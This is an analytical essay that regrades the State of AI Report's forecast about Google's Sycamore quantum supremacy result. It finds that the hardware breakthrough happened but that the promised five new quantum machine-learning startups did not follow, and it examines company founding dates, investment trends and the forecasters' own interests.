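Google's estimate that a classical computer would need 10,000 years lost credibility within a week. Its claim that no classical computer could practically match Sycamore was reasonable in 2019, and nobody had completed a counterexample when Hogarth and Benaich graded their forecast a year later. That claim is now false, because GPUs can match the samples in minutes. The case for quantum supremacy today rests on the larger experiments.

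The forecast, however, was for "a major breakthrough in quantum computing hardware", and a chip can be one without outperforming every supercomputer. Google's critics praised the hardware. IBM called the experiment "an excellent demonstration of the progress in superconducting-based quantum computing", with "state-of-the-art gate fidelities". In *Google claimed quantum supremacy in 2019* (2019), Preskill told Science News that the most significant thing was that Google had "built a really good piece of hardware". The physicist Lieven Vandersypen of Delft University of Technology told Vice that the task was artificial and useless, but he was extremely impressed that a system of more than 50 qubits had error rates below 1%.

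Google met this half of Benaich and Hogarth's forecast, although IBM had a 53-qubit processor of its own and Sycamore could be described more mildly as "progress", one good step in a steady series from Bristlecone to Willow. Nobody had previously controlled so many qubits well enough to get a measurable signal from a circuit this complex, and that is a fair standard for a major breakthrough. The later simulations don't change this, because a better classical algorithm has no effect on how well Sycamore's gates worked.

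## Did five new quantum machine-learning startups follow?

Five new startups probably did not follow. All four companies that Hogarth and Benaich named in their grade existed before the forecast. A search for others finds only one possible quantum machine-learning startup from the right months, and no sign that Google's result led anyone to start it. On the forecast's original wording, a miss would have been a fairer grade than "Sort of".

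### The four companies in the grade

Cambridge Quantum and QC Ware started in 2014 and Xanadu in 2016. Rahko started in 2018, according to *Rahko acquired by Odyssey Therapeutics* by Balderton, the venture capital firm that led Rahko's first funding round.

The other three were already well known when Google made its announcement. Three weeks earlier, *Nature* had published a feature on quantum investment, now available as Scientific American's *The Quantum Gold Rush*. It lists Cambridge Quantum among the software startups that had raised tens of millions of dollars, reports that QC Ware raised $6.5 million in 2018, and quotes Xanadu's founder, Christian Weedbrook.

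Rahko is the only one of the four that could easily be mistaken for a new company. On 17 October 2019, six days before Google's announcement, The Quantum Insider's *Quantum machine learning startup gets backing to expand team* (2019) reported that the London company had raised £1.3 million. Rahko wanted to use quantum machine learning to simulate chemistry, which could help with drugs, batteries and advanced materials. Google's paper had leaked four weeks earlier, so the leak could conceivably have helped Rahko close the round, but it can't explain why the company started, because that happened in 2018.

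| Company | Started | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Quantum | 2014 | Merged with Honeywell's quantum business in 2021 to form Quantinuum, which had a market value of $9.62 billion in October 2026 |
| QC Ware | 2014 | Later launched Promethium, chemistry software that runs on GPUs |
| Xanadu | 2016 | Went public in 2026 and was worth more than $500 million that October |
| Rahko | 2018 | Sold to the biotechnology company Odyssey Therapeutics in January 2022 |

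*The landscape of quantum technology companies in 2026*, an industry survey by Seskir, Koçak and Aydinoglu (2026), gives the market values. Quantinuum and Xanadu were both worth less in mid-October than at the end of their first day of trading. The Pharma Letter's *Odyssey Therapeutics buys quantum machine learning firm Rahko* (2022) gives the date of the Rahko sale.

The count of four is hard to defend on any consistent rule. It should have been zero if companies had to be new, and at least five if older ones were acceptable. Quantum Computing Report, a website that tracks the industry, lists NetraMark, a Toronto-area company that dates from late 2015 and uses "classical and quantum machine learning" to rescue failing clinical trials. With NetraMark as the fifth company, the forecasters could have graded their prediction "Yes".

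### Startups the graders could have missed

Quantum Computing Report also gives a founding date and a short description for most of the startups on its list. Among companies with names from A to M, these are the ones dated between October 2019, the month of Google's announcement, and the grading on 1 October 2020:

| Company | Founded | Business |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Quantum Computing (UK) | October 2019 | Consulting, mainly on optimization |
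| Aspen Quantum Consulting (US) | January 2020 | Consulting for investors and inventors |
| infinityQ (Canada) | January 2020 | Room-temperature hardware that exploits quantum effects |
| LQUOM (Japan) | January 2020 | Long-distance quantum communication |
| Classiq (Israel) | Early 2020 | Software for designing quantum algorithms |
| Alice&Bob (France) | February 2020 | Quantum computers |
| Duality Quantum Photonics (UK) | February 2020 | Quantum hardware that uses light |
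| Algorithmiq (Finland) | May 2020 | Quantum algorithms for drug discovery |
| eleQtron (Germany) | May 2020 | Quantum computers that use trapped ions |
| Dark Star Quantum Computing Laboratories (US) | July 2020 | Quantum software and simulation for government and industry |
| Inception Q (US) | July 2020 | Quantum image processing for mapping connections in the brain |
| BosonQ Psi (India) | August 2020 | Engineering simulation |

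None of them describes its business as quantum machine learning. The last three also missed the forecast's deadline at the end of June.

Apply Science, an applied mathematics company near Milan, is the best candidate, but it is not in the table because its founding month is unknown. It started in 2019 and works on quantum neural networks, a form of quantum machine learning. It qualifies if it opened in the last ten weeks of that year. BardeenQ Labs, a Californian company also founded in 2019, planned "quantum AI chips" for self-driving cars, but its listing describes hardware and doesn't mention machine learning.

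A strict count, limited to companies that say they do quantum machine learning, gives zero or one. A looser count might include BardeenQ Labs, as well as Algorithmiq, which aimed at drug discovery as Rahko did. The total is then at most three by the deadline, or four by the time the forecast was graded if Inception Q is included.

Companies with names from N to Z could add to these numbers, especially since so many quantum companies have names that begin with Q. A loose count might well reach five. A strict count includes at most one company from A to M, so reaching five would require at least four more from N to Z, which seems unlikely.

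The Quantum Insider's *Five For 20* (2022) gives similar evidence. It profiles five companies from 2020: Algorithmiq, BosonQ Psi, Classiq, infinityQ and Orange Quantum Systems, a Dutch company that helps laboratories test and calibrate quantum chips. None of the profiles mentions machine learning. None mentions Google either, although short company profiles rarely explain why the founders started their companies.

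The forecast was so specific that it excluded Classiq, which makes tools for designing quantum programs of all kinds, not just machine learning. Classiq's founders started the company within months of Google's announcement, and Intel agreed in October 2026 to buy it for about $1.9 billion.

### Did more companies form after the announcement?

If Google's result triggered a wave of startups, more companies should have appeared in the months that followed. The dates in Quantum Computing Report's list allow a rough test. Company formation varies with the seasons, and January is popular, so the fairest comparison is with the same eight months of other years. Among companies with names from A to M and a known founding month, the numbers are:

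| Period | Quantum companies founded |
|---|---|
| November 2017 to June 2018 | 4 |
| November 2018 to June 2019 | 8 |
| November 2019 to June 2020 | 8 |
| November 2020 to June 2021 | 12 |

The counts include Classiq, whose founding date is given only as "early 2020". Company formation doubled in the year before Google's announcement, then stayed level in the eight months after it. The numbers are small, and the pandemic may have kept some founders from starting companies in the spring of 2020. Still, the counts show no immediate rush, even with quantum companies of every kind included.

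The larger surveys disagree about the longer trend. JRC's *EU role in the global quantum race*, a 2025 brief from the European Commission's research service, reports that company creation slowed worldwide after 2018, probably because quantum technology lacked clear commercial uses. Seskir and colleagues found the same apparent peak when they mapped 441 companies in 2022, but it does not appear in their new survey of 1,092 companies that began with a quantum focus. In the new survey, about 55 companies a year started in 2015–2019 and about 119 a year in 2021–2025.

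The new survey is more convincing because researchers take time to notice young companies, so any survey tends to undercount those founded in its latest years. That lag also makes it harder to blame Hogarth and Benaich for finding few new startups in 2020, when some of the companies in the table above may have had little public presence.

The rise to 12 in 2020–21 could be a delayed effect of Google's result, but other explanations fit equally well. One is government spending, which was already heavy before Sycamore. In 2018 the European Union launched a $1.1 billion quantum programme, and that December the United States passed a $1.2 billion initiative. Seskir and colleagues compared the number of new companies in the three years before and after each country's first major quantum policy document. The number rose from 26 to 57 in the United States and from 6 to 27 in Germany, whose documents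 both date from 2018.

The "after" period in both countries is 2019 to 2021, which includes Google's announcement, so these figures can't be used to separate the effect of public money from the effect of Sycamore. They also aren't firm evidence that either had an effect, since the number of companies was growing almost everywhere. Of the 12 countries in the comparison, six had a smaller share of the world's new quantum companies after their policy document than before it.

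Quantum machine learning already had an organized source of startups. The Creative Destruction Lab, a programme based at the University of Toronto that gives young companies mentors and introductions to investors, opened a quantum machine-learning stream in 2017. NetraMark went through the stream, and Agnostiq, a Toronto quantum software company that dates from August 2018, was in the lab's 2018/19 intake. In June 2019, an observer could reasonably have expected more such startups within a year, with or without a Google breakthrough. Five new ones would therefore have been weak evidence that Google's result had prompted them, unless their founders had said so.

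### Where the money went

Investment in quantum companies was already rising before Sycamore, and it rose further afterward. *Nature*'s analysis found that quantum companies raised at least $450 million from private investors in 2017 and 2018, more than four times the $104 million of the previous two years. McKinsey's *Quantum technologies' investment slump* puts the average for 2014 to 2019 at about $200 million a year. Annual investment then rose to a record $2.35 billion in 2022 and fell to $1.71 billion in 2023 as investors turned partly to generative AI.

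As the forecast's 12 months ended, The Quantum Insider's *The Quantum Gold Rush updated* (2020) reported on 30 June that 2020 was already the biggest year so far for quantum funding. Much of the money came from a single deal. PsiQuantum, a company started in 2016 that builds quantum computers that use light, raised $215 million, more than the whole industry raised in an average year, according to McKinsey's figures.

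That fits a wider shift towards older companies. According to JRC, early-stage venture investment in quantum companies had been declining since 2017, and in 2020 later-stage deals made up more than half of the total for the first time. If Google's announcement led investors to put in more money, it probably helped companies that already had laboratories and staff much more than founders with new ideas for quantum machine learning.

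### Why a better chip might not produce machine-learning startups

The forecast's reasoning was plausible. A famous result makes a field look less speculative, which helps founders raise money and hire. It can also persuade researchers that the hardware will be ready by the time they have a product. Large companies may start paying for advice. Some already did in 2019, when QC Ware had contracts in aerospace and finance, although no one was yet benefiting from quantum algorithms.

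In March 2020 Google also released TensorFlow Quantum, a free software library that founders could use to build machine-learning models combining quantum circuits with ordinary neural networks. Developers could test these models by simulating small quantum computers on classical ones. The release is the most direct link between Google and quantum machine learning in the forecast period, but it came less than four months before the deadline. Xanadu had already released a similar library, PennyLane, in 2018.

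One larger obstacle was the eight-month deadline. Robert Schoelkopf, a Yale physicist, decided in 2015 to build a quantum computer commercially, and his company, Quantum Circuits, opened its specialist laboratory in January 2019. Software startups need less equipment, but even Rahko, which began in 2018, did not announce its seed funding until October 2019.

Software was also the harder part of the industry to fund. Twenty quantum software companies raised a combined total of just over $110 million from 2012 to 2018. Matt Johnson, QC Ware's chief executive, told *Nature* that the money tended to come from the investment arms of large corporations, and that investors interested only in profit were not so keen yet. Weedbrook saw the large sums going to software-only companies as a sign of hype, but he had a stake in the argument because Xanadu also builds hardware.

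The most basic problem was that nobody had shown that a quantum computer would be better at useful machine learning. In 2018 Ewin Tang, then a student of Aaronson's, weakened one of the best arguments that it would be. A well-known quantum algorithm for recommending products had seemed exponentially faster than any classical one, but Tang found a classical algorithm that removed the exponential gap. Sycamore didn't restore that gap, because better hardware can't give a quantum algorithm an advantage that the algorithm itself lacks.

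Evidence of a quantum advantage in machine learning was still thin in 2025 and 2026. Google's quantum echoes and IBM's sampling experiments, two of the main recent claims of quantum advantage, don't involve learning from data. The market provides some indirect evidence. Seskir and colleagues found AI work at 44% of the quantum companies in their survey, up from 32% in the earliest records they could assess, but this includes ordinary AI that needs no quantum computer. They also found 15 companies that had left quantum technology, several of them for AI or other classical products. Qubrid, for example, advertised quantum services for machine learning in 2023 and now focuses on GPU infrastructure and AI models. This doesn't rule out a future advantage, but a founder in 2019 would have found little evidence of a proven one.

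### Regrading the forecast

The right grade depends on how much of the original sentence one enforces.

| Reading | Startups that count | Grade | 2019 score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four named companies count, whatever their age | 4 | Partial | 75% | 57.2% |
| Only companies founded after Google's announcement count | 0 or 1 on a strict definition | Miss | 67% | 56.5% |
| Google's result must have prompted the founding | None known | Miss | 67% | 56.5% |

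With half credit for partials, the overall figure is (33 + 6.5) / 69 = 57.2%. Counting this partial as a miss would lower it to (33 + 6) / 69 = 56.5%, while the strict figure would stay at 48%. The score for 2019 would fall to 67%, and 2020, at 69%, would replace it as the best year in State of AI Report's record.

The grade that Hogarth and Benaich chose is defensible. They named the right company and the right kind of advance, which most readers would remember as the main part of the prediction. They were also right that the number of quantum startups would grow. They didn't give themselves a full "Yes", although they could have claimed one by listing a few more existing companies. Someone who sees the forecast as two predictions, one right and one wrong, could fairly award it half a point.

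But the forecast joined the two parts with "triggering". Four new startups would have been close enough to five to call the forecast partly right, but zero or one is too few. The second reading is best because "new" is in the original wording and anyone can check a founding date. Under that reading the forecast missed, and we don't have to settle the harder question of what motivated the founders.

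The two men graded their own forecasts, so they had an interest in a good record. Hogarth, as Phasecraft's chair, also stood to gain if people thought quantum software was taking off. The deck disclosed that role, but not beside the grade, where it would have been more useful to readers. There is no evidence that either interest affected the result. Failing to check the startups' founding dates would explain the error just as well.
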